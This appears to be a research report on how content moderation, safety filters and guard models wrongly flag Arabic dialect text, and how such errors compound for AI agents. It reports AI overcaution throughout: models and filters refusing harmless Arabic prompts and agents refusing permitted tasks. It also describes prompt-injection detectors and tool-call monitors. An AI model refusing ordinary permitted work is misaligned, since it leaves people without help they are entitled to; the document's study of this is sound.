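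GPT-5.6 Terra flagged roughly one in five of the comments that all three annotators agreed were not sexist. The specially trained classifiers flagged 12–14% of these comments, and four language models built for Arabic flagged between 27% and 52%. These rates would probably be lower on a random sample of posts, because all the comments came from videos on gender-related subjects and the researchers deliberately included many that were likely to be sexist.

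Medical vocabulary may cause similar trouble. SMEX reported in 2025 that platforms were systematically removing medically accurate health information in Arabic.

### Translation into English

Some systems translate a post into English before judging it, which adds another chance for error. For example, *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", which suggests that the person died for a cause even where the Arabic doesn't. The word "terrorists", which a translation added to Instagram profiles in 2023, had no basis in the Arabic at all.

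A classifier that received either translation could make a mistake even if it handled English perfectly. But translation doesn't necessarily make moderation worse on average. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested models on software-generated transcripts of calls in Levantine Arabic, which may have contained transcription errors. Translating the transcripts into English before classifying them did not reduce performance. The researchers suggest that the models' much greater exposure to English may have made up for what the translation lost. They tested only one set of calls and one translation model.

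Bazaid and Zubiaga found a related advantage for English. When they kept the comments in Arabic, language models did better with English instructions than with Arabic ones in 34 of 40 comparisons, even though most of the models had been built for Arabic. Translation has caused at least one serious and well-documented error, but the tests don't support a general rule against it. None of them used posts about war or armed groups, where the translation of a single word can matter most.

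### Errors by dialect

*ArabicDialectSafety*, published in August 2026, is the most direct comparison of safety classifiers across Arabic dialects. It contains 24,051 prompts that people might send to a chatbot, written in Modern Standard Arabic and in Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic. Paid annotators wrote the prompts and labeled each one safe or unsafe. The harmful prompts cover self-harm, violence, harassment, fraud, bullying, hate speech and adult content. About a fifth are harmless, such as a question in Syrian Arabic about the difference between a compliment and harassment.

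Zaghouani and colleagues used 70% of the prompts for training, 10% for tuning and the remaining 4,810 for testing. They compared seven systems by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on harmless and harmful prompts:

- MARBERTv2, a language model that had already learned from about a billion dialect tweets, scored 0.95 after training on the new prompts.
- A simple program that counts words and short strings of letters scored 0.93.
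- A classifier built on a general multilingual model scored 0.87.
- Four small chatbot models (Fanar, Jais, Qwen and Llama), which saw only 14 labeled examples, scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

Telling the systems which dialect they were reading made little difference to these scores.

MARBERTv2 wrongly flagged 64 (about 6.6%) of the harmless prompts and missed 79 (about 2%) of the harmful ones. It wrongly flagged fewer prompts than it missed, but at a higher rate, because there were about four times as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

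Prompts in the Moroccan dialect made up a tenth of the test but accounted for roughly 60 of the 143 errors. The published scores imply that MARBERTv2 wrongly flagged about one in eight harmless Moroccan prompts and missed about one in eight harmful ones.

Zaghouani and colleagues think the likely reason is that models are pretrained on too little Maghrebi text. The dataset itself has more Moroccan prompts than Egyptian, Palestinian or Algerian ones. But MARBERTv2 scored 0.95 on Algerian, which is also a Maghrebi dialect and has fewer than half as many prompts as Moroccan.

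Classifiers may have scored lower on Moroccan partly because the test was harder. All 652 harmless Moroccan prompts concern self-harm, violence or harassment, and many resemble harmful prompts on the same subjects. In Egyptian, Algerian and Palestinian, every harmless prompt belongs to the adult-content category. Algerian and Palestinian have no harmful prompts in that category, so a classifier could separate safe from unsafe prompts in those two dialects by topic alone. Standard Arabic is a fairer comparison, since its harmless prompts cover the same three subjects as the Moroccan ones. MARBERTv2 scored 0.96 on standard Arabic and 0.85 on Moroccan, so some of the gap probably comes from the dialect.

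A second classifier had the same weakness. Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, trained a version of Jais on prompts from *ArabicDialectSafety* for a competition organized by Alam and colleagues, where it tied for first place with a macro-F1 of 0.984. For each of the five dialects, the competition's test set has as many prompts as the *ArabicDialectSafety* test set, so the two classifiers were probably tested on the same prompts. The table's error counts for Jais are calculated from its published accuracy and totals in each dialect.

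| Variety | MARBERTv2 score | Harmless prompts flagged by Jais | Harmful prompts missed by Jais |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 | about 45 of 3,380 (1%) | about 20 of 1,950 (1%) |
| Palestinian | 0.97 | 1 of 88 (1%) | 2 of 260 (1%) |
| Egyptian | 0.96 | 1 of 38 (3%) | 0 of 400 |
| Syrian | 0.96 | 12 of about 290 (4%) | 12 of about 740 (2%) |
| Algerian | 0.95 | 3 of 40 (8%) | 1 of 153 (1%) |
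| Moroccan | 0.85 | 20 of 123 (16%) | 10 of 346 (3%) |

Jais missed far fewer harmful Moroccan prompts than MARBERTv2, but it wrongly flagged at least as many harmless ones. One in six harmless Moroccan prompts was wrongly flagged, which is not apparent from the overall score of 0.984.

The counts for Palestinian, Egyptian and Algerian are too small to rank those dialects, and most of the harmless Standard Arabic prompts came from another, probably easier, collection. Syrian is a more useful comparison. About a third of the harmless Syrian prompts are in the adult-content category. Even if all 12 Syrian prompts that Jais wrongly flagged were about the three harder subjects, it would have flagged only about 6% of the harmless Syrian prompts on those subjects, compared with 16% of the Moroccan ones.

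But Moroccan isn't always the hardest dialect. In the sexism study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on Moroccan comments (0.84) and worst on Egyptian ones (0.74). The Egyptian annotators labeled the fewest comments sexist, so they may have applied a different standard. A low score can mean that a model misreads a dialect or that its labels differ from those of the particular annotators.

Images with text are even harder to classify. In the same competition, Khelili and Abdeli (2026), in *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, built a classifier for hateful Arabic memes. It missed 44 of 148 hateful memes, and they describe such misses as its main error. But its accuracy of 79.4% on 500 memes implies 103 errors, so it must also have flagged 59 harmless memes. It misjudged a larger share of hateful memes (30%) than harmless ones (17%), but more than a third of the memes it flagged were harmless.

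### Moderators outside their own dialect

The tests described so far used labels from native speakers, but platforms have often worked with less suitable labels. For the Maghrebi study, Elswah interviewed six current and former content moderators, six people who worked or had worked at Meta, Twitter, YouTube or TikTok, and two digital rights advocates. The study also included five focus groups and a survey of 111 internet users in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria.

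Moderators at TikTok and Meta said they received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. An Egyptian might have to judge a Tunisian video, Elswah explains in *Content Moderation in the Global South*. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a "lack of [understanding of] the language". Moderators also had little time to check an unfamiliar phrase. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Both mistakes and slow work could reduce their pay.

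About 41% of users surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted their content, and most of them thought the reason was political. A user who sees only that a post has disappeared can't tell whether a moderator objected to its politics or misunderstood its dialect. Both could be true, especially for posts about Palestine.

The study is valuable because moderators rarely speak publicly about their work, but the accounts of six moderators can't establish how many errors come from unfamiliar dialects. The survey was small, and nearly half of its respondents were Tunisian. The interviews took place between March and May 2024, before Meta began routing Arabic posts by dialect.

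### The label loop

A moderator's mistaken decision can end up in a classifier's training data. The companies that supply labeled training data also give Arabic posts to annotators from any country in the region, according to Elswah, so an annotator may not know a post's dialect. Academic datasets often have the same problem or don't report enough to rule it out. In *Toxic language detection*, Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni (2023) reviewed Arabic datasets of abusive language and found that almost 60% of the publications did not report which dialects the annotators knew.

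Annotators' familiarity with a dialect affects how they label it. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy compared readers' judgments of sarcasm with labels from the people who wrote the sentences, and found that readers were more accurate in their own dialect. Bergman and Diab, two researchers at Meta, found in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (2022) that annotators were more lenient about hate speech in their own dialect. Native speakers may recognize a joke that outsiders take for an insult, or they may be more willing to excuse real abuse. Sarcasm is therefore a clearer test of how well annotators understand a dialect, because the writers know whether they were being sarcastic.

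Labels for harmless posts may be especially unreliable. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) examined existing datasets in which posts had been randomly assigned to annotators who spoke various dialects. In eight of 12 comparisons on tasks such as detecting hate speech and sarcasm, annotators agreed less often when a post was more dialectal. The pattern was most consistent for posts that most annotators had labeled harmless or neutral. One explanation is that a reader can recognize an offensive comment from a single phrase, such as *ya hashara* ("you insect"), but has to understand the whole comment to be sure it's harmless.

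These mistakes can then reinforce themselves:

1. Reviewers who don't know a dialect label some harmless posts as violations.
2. The classifier learns from those labels and gives higher scores to similar posts.
3. The platform sends high-scoring posts to reviewers, so more harmless posts in that dialect reach people who may misread them.
4. The reviewers' decisions become training data for the next version.

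A made-up example shows how quickly the labels can deteriorate. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts in one dialect, 100 of which break the rules, and reviewers correctly label all 100 as violations. Reviewers who know the dialect also mislabel 5% of the 900 harmless posts, or 45, so about 31% of the posts they label as violations are harmless. Reviewers who don't know the dialect mislabel 20%, or 180, which raises the harmless share to 64%. The classifier would then learn what a violation looks like mainly from harmless posts.

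Posts that the classifier scores low may never reach a reviewer, so the next training set can also lack ordinary, harmless examples. Bazaid and Zubiaga guarded against a similar problem when they used an AI model to find comments that were likely to be sexist. They made sure that more than half of the comments they sent to annotators were ones the model had not picked.

Researchers have tested separate parts of the loop, but no one has published a study that follows it from start to finish on a platform. Annotators' familiarity with a dialect affects their labels. There is also strong evidence that a classifier will flag too many harmless prompts if its training set contains too few harmless examples. In the competition data, about 80% of the training prompts were harmful, compared with 49% of the test prompts. When Khairallah and Zubiaga trained Jais on the training prompts alone, it flagged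 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, although only 3,851 were harmful. It therefore wrongly flagged at least 2,575 of the 3,958 harmless ones, or 65%.

Adding 7,607 harmless prompts in standard Arabic to Jais's training data reduced the number of prompts it flagged to 3,888, close to the number that were actually harmful. The improvement may be smaller on other test sets, because the added prompts came from AraSafe, an earlier collection that also supplied part of this test set. Jais may have partly learned to recognize that collection's style.

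## Do the guardrails of AI models wrongly refuse Arabic?

One leading model refused to explain everyday Iraqi words, and some smaller models refuse many harmless Arabic prompts. But the studies that found these refusals did not test the same prompts in English, so they can't show that Arabic speakers fare worse than English speakers.

### Seven everyday Iraqi words

Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Mizan*, compared 27 AI systems on Iraqi Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic. Both researchers belong to a team at the Iraqi prime minister's office that is building a national language model. They wrote new questions instead of translating an existing test, and native speakers checked each one. Software scored every system on 190 items:

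- 50 multiple-choice questions on Iraqi dialect and 50 on Iraq itself
- 40 multiple-choice questions in standard Arabic
- 50 made-up official letters, from which the system had to extract details such as the date and the sender

Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, answered every standard Arabic question correctly. It returned nothing for seven of the Iraqi questions, which asked about *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good"), *jahhal* ("children"), *chaykhana* (a traditional teahouse), *ya-m'awwad* (a friendly form of address), *chan* (a form of "to be") and *da* (which marks an action in progress).

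To rule out a technical fault, Alseelawi and Aljumaily ran the test three times and allowed up to four times as much text in the reply. The same seven questions got blank replies each time. The researchers also sent these questions both through an intermediary service and directly to Anthropic. Either way, the response was marked as a refusal in the category "cyber", with a note about restrictions on "violative cyber content".

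Fable 5 refused six of the 50 questions on dialect, or 12%. Because there were so few questions, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 6% to 24%. It refused seven of the 190 items overall, or 3.7%, so the seventh was presumably a question about Iraq. The refusals counted as wrong answers and helped put Fable 5 in 16th place. If it had answered all seven correctly, its Iraqi score would have risen from 77.3 to about 82, level with Anthropic's Opus 5. The other 26 systems, including two newer Claude models without Fable 5's extra safeguards, refused nothing.

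All seven refusals were plainly false positives, but it's less certain that dialect caused them. Only 20 of the standard Arabic questions tested comprehension. If six refusals had been spread at random among all 70 comprehension questions, the chance of none being in standard Arabic would have been about one in eight. Dialect alone also wasn't enough to trigger a refusal, because Fable 5 answered the other 44 questions on dialect.

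Alseelawi and Aljumaily think the safety training included too little dialect, so ordinary Iraqi words registered as abnormal. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have replaced only *khosh* in the question with its standard equivalent to see whether the word itself triggered the refusal.

### The filter behind the refusals

The "cyber" label suggests that the refusals came from a separate filter rather than from Fable 5's own training to decline requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a two-stage check. A small program called a probe first screens every request by examining numbers the model computes internally. If the probe flags something, a separate guard model examines it, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. If this check caused the refusals, the probe must have flagged a question about a teahouse, and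 the guard model must have failed to correct the mistake.

Anthropic trained the filter on harmful cyber exchanges, variations on them and machine-generated attacks, with extra weight on long tasks carried out by AI agents. A short question about Iraqi vocabulary has little in common with any of these. In its description of the training, Anthropic doesn't say how much harmless text it included or in which languages. The proportion matters, because too few harmless examples made Khairallah and Zubiaga's classifier flag most harmless prompts.

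In a test, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

Fable 5's filters also affect ordinary work that has nothing to do with Arabic. Before Fable 5 launched, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it on a general set of useful tasks. An older model, Opus 4.8, replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of them, mostly science questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes that figure but says the cyber and biology filters seem "quite sensitive".

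A false positive does less harm when another model answers the flagged request. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's filter has flagged, so an Iraqi using Anthropic's chat app might still have learned what *khosh* means. Alseelawi and Aljumaily used the API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, and got no answer.

Anthropic's own tests found far fewer refusals. Its researchers gave Fable 5 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in seven languages, including Arabic. The model refused 0.01% of them through the API and 0.49% in the chat app. These rates combine all seven languages, but they still limit how high the Arabic rate could have been. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and every refusal was in Arabic, the Arabic rate would have been about 0.07% through the API and 3.4% in the app, both well below the 12% in Mizan.

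Both sets of results can be right. Anthropic ran its test with model switching turned on, so if the filter blocked a prompt and Opus 4.8 then answered it, that probably did not count as a refusal. Anthropic also lists the language only as "Arabic", so the prompts may have contained little or no dialect.

Anthropic adjusted the filter for the next version of the model, Fable 5.1, and its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. The new filter is still more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5, and Anthropic accepts that it will block some harmless uses as a precaution. The card describes false positives only in general, so it doesn't settle whether Fable 5.1 would explain *khosh*.

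### Harmless prompts in standard Arabic

Most of Mizan's questions were on bland subjects. People also ask chatbots about medicine, law and the news, where harmless and harmful questions can share much of their vocabulary. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tested five models on 12,077 prompts, 10,823 of them harmless, from AraSafe, a collection that people wrote mostly in standard Arabic. They used a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to classify each response as a refusal or not. The table shows the results before they tried to improve the models.

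| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar (9B) | 28.8% | 74.7% |
| ALLaM (7B) | 19.4% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 10.6% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 9.5% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 8.3% | 69.9% |

Fanar and ALLaM, the two models built for Arabic, refused harmless prompts at the highest rates of the five models. Fanar refused more harmless prompts than ALLaM but fewer harmful ones, so greater caution alone doesn't explain its high rate. Five models are too few to show that specializing in Arabic causes wrongful refusals, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid them.

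Even the lowest rate of wrongful refusal produces many mistakes when most prompts are harmless. The larger Qwen model refused about 894 harmless prompts and 876 harmful ones, so about half of its refusals were wrong. For Fanar, the share was 77%.

Qwen3Guard made mistakes as a judge, so Zbib and colleagues had people check 300 responses. Its labels matched the final human labels on 88.7% of them. Qwen3Guard labelled 16.7% of the responses to harmless prompts as refusals, while people labelled 23.3% as refusals, so the real benign refusal rates may be higher than those in the table. But the researchers chose the 300 responses to cover different categories, so readers can't simply apply the same correction to the whole test.

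All five models are small, with at most about 9 billion parameters, and the Llama and Qwen models are several generations old, so these rates don't describe today's leading chatbots. Anthropic's much lower rate for Fable 5 came from different prompts, so the gap doesn't measure how much models have improved.

### Dialects and Arabizi

Zbib and colleagues also compared different ways of writing the same prompts. They used 520 harmless prompts, 270 of them on sensitive subjects, and 210 harmful ones. AI models converted them into Egyptian and Levantine Arabic and into Arabizi, and a program produced a deliberately corrupted version. The table gives the share of harmless prompts refused.

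| Model | Standard | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8% | 31.3% | 17.1% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 | 16.0% | 24.8% | 22.1% | 49.6% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (3B) | 6.0% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 4.0% | 7.5% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| Fanar | 5.8% | 7.7% | 5.2% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

ALLaM and Llama refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in Arabizi. The other three models refused between 3% and 15%, and Fanar refused slightly fewer than in standard Arabic. In Levantine Arabic, the refusal rate for harmless prompts rose by about six percentage points for ALLaM and Llama but barely changed for the others.

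All five models became worse at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones in Arabizi. In standard Arabic, ALLaM refused 94.8% of the harmful prompts and about 11% of the harmless ones. In Arabizi, it refused 70.0% of the harmful prompts and about 45% of the harmless ones. For the smaller Qwen model, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 80 percentage points to eight, mainly because it stopped refusing most harmful prompts.

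The Arabizi was artificial, which weakens the result. Two people checked 30 of the converted prompts and found 22 natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning. Qwen3Guard was only 77.5% accurate at recognizing refusals in the Arabizi test, and the human annotators agreed only 75% of the time. Errors on that scale could easily explain Fanar's small drop but are unlikely to explain all of ALLaM's increase from 11% to 45%.

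The subject of a question matters as well as its dialect. ALLaM refused many harmless Egyptian prompts in this test, but a version of it refused none of Mizan's 100 multiple-choice questions about Iraqi dialect and Iraq. Mizan also contains 50 questions on sensitive Iraqi subjects, but people have not yet judged the answers, so its finding that 26 systems refused nothing covers only vocabulary, general knowledge and official letters.

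### Guard models that check Arabic answers

Even if a chatbot answers a harmless question, a guard model can block the answer. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compared three guard models' verdicts with human judgments of 1,440 Arabic answers. The researchers collected the answers by giving harmful prompts to three chatbots built for Arabic (Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1). Two experts labeled each answer, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 610 answers unsafe and 830 safe, a category that can include refusals and warnings.

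The counts in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Guard model | Accuracy | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 543 of 610 (89%) | 153 of 830 (18%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 143 of 610 (23%) | 32 of 830 (4%) |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 41 of 610 (7%) | 21 of 830 (3%) |

A program that called every answer safe would have been 57.6% accurate, almost as good as PolyGuard. PolyGuard had few false positives only because it flagged so little, and a third of the answers it did flag were safe. When two of the three guards had to agree, they caught only 28.5% of unsafe answers, because Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard usually outvoted Qwen3Guard.

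Qwen3Guard's false positives depended heavily on the subject. It wrongly flagged 31 of 87 safe answers to prompts about child sexual exploitation, but only one of 77 to prompts about defamation. One possible reason is that a refusal to help with a sexual crime may still have to mention the crime. Abdelnasser and colleagues also used a strict setting, which counts answers that Qwen3Guard labels "controversial" as unsafe.

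The 18% rate overstates how often Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag answers in the full test, because the researchers deliberately included many answers in the labeled sample that at least one guard model had flagged. Qwen3Guard flagged about 11% of all the answers from the three chatbots. If 22% of those flags were wrong, as in the labeled sample, it wrongly flagged roughly 2.5% of all the answers. The rate could differ in everyday conversations, since every prompt in the test was harmful.

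These results don't show whether guard models misread dialect. Five-sixths of the prompts in the sample were in dialect, but the chatbots replied in standard Arabic 98.5% of the time. The sample also had no English answers, so it can't show whether the guard models were less accurate in Arabic than in English.

The chatbots Karnak and Fanar 2 appear to have let more harmful answers through when prompts were in dialect. With each kind of harm weighted equally, Qwen3Guard rated 21.5% of Karnak's answers unsafe in standard Arabic and an average of 25.4% across five dialects. Fanar 2's rate rose from 11.4% to 12.9%, while ALLaM 2's showed no clear change. These results don't rule out more wrongful refusals in dialect as well, because Abdelnasser and colleagues did not test harmless prompts.

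### Does English fare better?

Researchers need equivalent prompts to compare languages, because the choice of prompts can change the refusal rate more than the choice of model. In standard Arabic, Fanar refused 28.8% of the harmless AraSafe prompts but only 5.8% of those in the dialect and Arabizi test. Comparing one of these figures with an English rate from another study would be weak evidence of how language affects refusals.

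Studies that compare English with other languages have found that models sometimes refuse more often in English and sometimes more often in the other language. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. More than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity, and the model refused 17.8% of the English prompts containing the phrase "Black person". The researchers suggest that GPT-5.2 refused because its safety training had made it sensitive to particular English wording. Google's Gemini refused none of the prompts in either language.

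*TukaBench* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in African languages, found no clear difference in refusals between English and six of those languages. It reports that models often refused around half of the harmless prompts, perhaps because they reacted to dangerous-sounding words rather than to the whole sentence. A high refusal rate for harmless prompts in one language is therefore not evidence of unequal treatment if the rate in English is just as high.

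English did fare better than Farsi in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes a model that was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi and often refused harmless questions. Farsi uses a form of the Arabic script but is an unrelated language, so the result can't replace a test of Arabic.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the internal patterns that lead models to refuse were similar across languages, but that harmful and harmless prompts were most clearly separated in English. This could explain why models make more mistakes in other languages. A model that separates the prompts less clearly might refuse more harmless ones, accept more harmful ones, or do both, much as the five models did with Arabizi. The finding doesn't predict which error will be more common in a given language.

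Informal language may also contribute to wrongful refusals. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which models wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. Sentence length did not explain the refusals in any of the languages tested, and the researchers suspected that slang, idioms and cultural references mattered more. If they are right, tests in formal Arabic could miss many of the refusals people encounter when they write in dialect.

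The evidence supports complaints about particular systems and kinds of Arabic better than a general complaint that guardrails wrongly refuse Arabic. Fable 5's filter wrongly blocked Iraqi vocabulary, and ALLaM and Llama refused far more harmless prompts in Arabizi than in standard Arabic. Fanar showed no such increase, and 26 of the 27 systems in Mizan refused nothing in either variety. None of these results establishes a difference in wrongful refusals between Arabic and English.

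Counting refusals can also miss people who get no useful answer. In *TukaBench*, models gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies to harmless prompts in African languages than in English, even though refusal rates were not clearly different. In Farsi, models often gave long explanations before refusing, and an automatic judge missed refusals that came later in the response. A comparison of English and Arabic using such a judge could show equal refusal rates even if Arabic speakers were getting less help.

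## How could the same errors arise around AI agents?

When a chatbot wrongly refuses a question, the user loses one answer. An agent passes through many checks during a task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the whole job. No study appears to have measured how often guardrails wrongly stop agents working in Arabic. The reasons to expect such errors come from tests in other languages, Arabic tests that didn't involve agents, and platforms' record of moderating Arabic speech.

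### Five checks on an email agent

Suppose a kitchen-supply shop in Amman uses an agent to handle its email. Each morning the owner asks it, in Jordanian dialect, to answer new messages and invoice everyone who has confirmed an order. The agent opens each message, looks up the stock, sends an invoice and drafts a reply. The table pairs an invented mistake in each of five checks with the platform failure it most resembles.

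| What the guardrail checks | How something harmless could fail | Similar platform failure |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's request | A guard model gives the unfamiliar dialect a high score | Threshold: hidden Instagram comments |
| A customer's email | The customer writes "ignore my previous message, I need six pans", and a detector reacts to the phrase | Word rule: *shaheed* |
| A tool call, such as sending an invoice | The customer is called Al-Aqsa Bakery, and part of the name is on a blocklist | List: #AlAqsa |
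| The draft reply | A filter translates the reply into English, and a street named after a *shaheed* becomes praise for a "martyr" | Translation: Instagram profiles |
| The shop's account | The provider counts the earlier flags and suspends the account | Accumulated strikes |

Guard models block some ordinary requests. The models described in *PGuard* (2026) blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, depending on the version. They also blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless answers, and the shop's draft replies would face the same kind of check. These rates are not specific to Arabic.

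Emails and web pages go through another check because they may contain a prompt injection, which is text planted to make an agent disobey its user. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that harmless text can contain the same trigger words as an attack. A detector may therefore do well on attacks and ordinary text but block realistic, harmless messages that contain those words.

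In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 detectors on 339 harmless tool outputs (the records, lists and confirmations that tools return to an agent). The outputs came from 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Two detectors flagged none of them, while another flagged 78.5%. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest score to a message whose full text was "Password updated."

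A detector that handles ordinary emails well may fail inside an agent. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of tool outputs. Liu concludes that detectors work on text that resembles their training examples in form. Arabic dialect could be another unfamiliar form for a detector trained mostly on English, but Liu did not test this.

The shop's agent might also open a supplier's website to check a price. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leading models find prompt injections in web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 4–5% of the harmless pages, GPT-6 Astra 14–15%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 19–28%.

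In about a quarter of the attacked pages that Chen and colleagues collected, the injection shared no language with the rest of the page, and most often it was in English on a non-English page. A detector trained on such examples could learn to treat a sudden switch into English as suspicious. It could then wrongly flag a shop's Arabic emails because they contain English product names, though this is an inference, not a reported result.

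Some products now routinely check tool calls. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews potentially risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that the mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August, and that most Claude apps would follow from late October. At one customer, Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action, but that figure doesn't separate mistaken blocks from correct ones.

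Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A quick first stage wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage reviewed whatever the first had flagged, which reduced the rate to 0.4%. These employees work at a software company, so the rate may be different for a business working in Arabic.

An agent can also refuse a task without any outside filter. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in simulated workplaces, in conversations averaging about 15 turns. In the preliminary results, the models refused between 7% and 33% of permitted tasks, depending on the model. The shop could therefore lose an invoice even if every separate guard model worked perfectly.

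### How small error rates add up

Suppose the agent answers ten emails and goes through three checks for each, or 30 in all. If each check wrongly stops a harmless step with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the agent gets through all *n* checks with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one wrongful stop is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Some of the rates in the next table come from the systems above. The 2% figure is the false-positive rate that *Sentra-Guard* (2025) reports for its hardest Arabic test. *Sentra-Guard* describes a filter that translates prompts before checking them, and its result shows that high error rates in Arabic are not inevitable.

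| False-positive rate per check | Where a similar rate occurs | Chance of a wrongful stop in 30 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | Both stages of Claude Code's classifier | 11% |
| 1% | Illustration | 26% |
| 2% | Sentra-Guard's hardest Arabic test | 45% |
| 4% | PGuard's checks on user queries | 71% |
| 8.5% | The quick stage of Claude Code's classifier alone | 93% |

A 4% error rate may be tolerable for a chatbot that answers one question, but an agent that goes through 30 such checks would usually run into at least one error. These percentages come from applying each rate 30 times. They don't estimate how often the named products fail, because many actions skip the checks and the products handle blocks differently.

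Liu's results allow a rough test of the formula, because Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its outputs. The tasks averaged 3.5 outputs each. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of outputs, so the formula predicts that about 71% of tasks would stop, and 69.1% did. For Prompt Guard 1, an older detector from Meta, the formula predicts 74%, but only 53.6% stopped.

Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 (about 108 compared with 102) but stopped fewer tasks (52 compared with 67). Both detectors processed the same tasks, so differences in task length can't explain the gap. Prompt Guard 1's errors were more concentrated, with several often falling in one task, which the formula assumes doesn't happen.

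### When retrying doesn't help

Errors cluster when the same text goes through many checks. The owner's request may accompany every tool call that a guard model reviews, and a customer's name will appear in the email, the invoice and the reply. If that text triggers the guard once, it will probably trigger it again. For example, Claude Fable 5 refused the same seven Iraqi questions in all three runs of Mizan.

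If a guard wrongly blocks 4% of checks across 1,000 tasks with 30 checks each, it makes 1,200 errors. If the errors are random, about 706 tasks will have at least one. Retrying each blocked step once would let most of these tasks continue, because the chance of the guard wrongly blocking the same step twice is only 0.16%. About 5% of all tasks would still get stuck.

Now suppose that all 1,200 errors come from 40 tasks, each containing a word that triggers the guard at every check. Only 4% of tasks are affected, rather than 71%, but no number of retries will finish them. These tasks may all belong to a few shops whose customers use the same dialect, and other users would see no errors.

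A limit on blocked actions can make repeated errors worse. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the system ends the run, according to Anthropic. The limit is meant to stop an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous, but wrongly blocked actions also count toward it, much as mistaken strikes count against users on platforms.

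If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that three particular harmless actions in a row would all fail would be about 1 in 16 million. But if the customer's name triggers the errors, the agent could reach the limit on its third attempt to send one invoice. The agent can often find a safer way to carry out a task, but an invoice to Al-Aqsa Bakery has to include the bakery's name.

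### Tests in several languages

The closest evidence on wrongful stops comes from Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*. They took 1,220 recorded agent steps, 868 of them safe, and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. Everything else stayed the same, including the action the guard had to judge, so any change in verdict had to come from the translation or from the guard's own inconsistency, which they measured separately.

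The effect of translation depended heavily on the guard. Nemotron 3.5, a mid-sized open model, wrongly blocked about 34% of safe steps in English and 39% in Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in the three languages it was tested in, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five languages. ShieldAgent, a model built to check agents, wrongly blocked fewer safe steps in every translation than in English.

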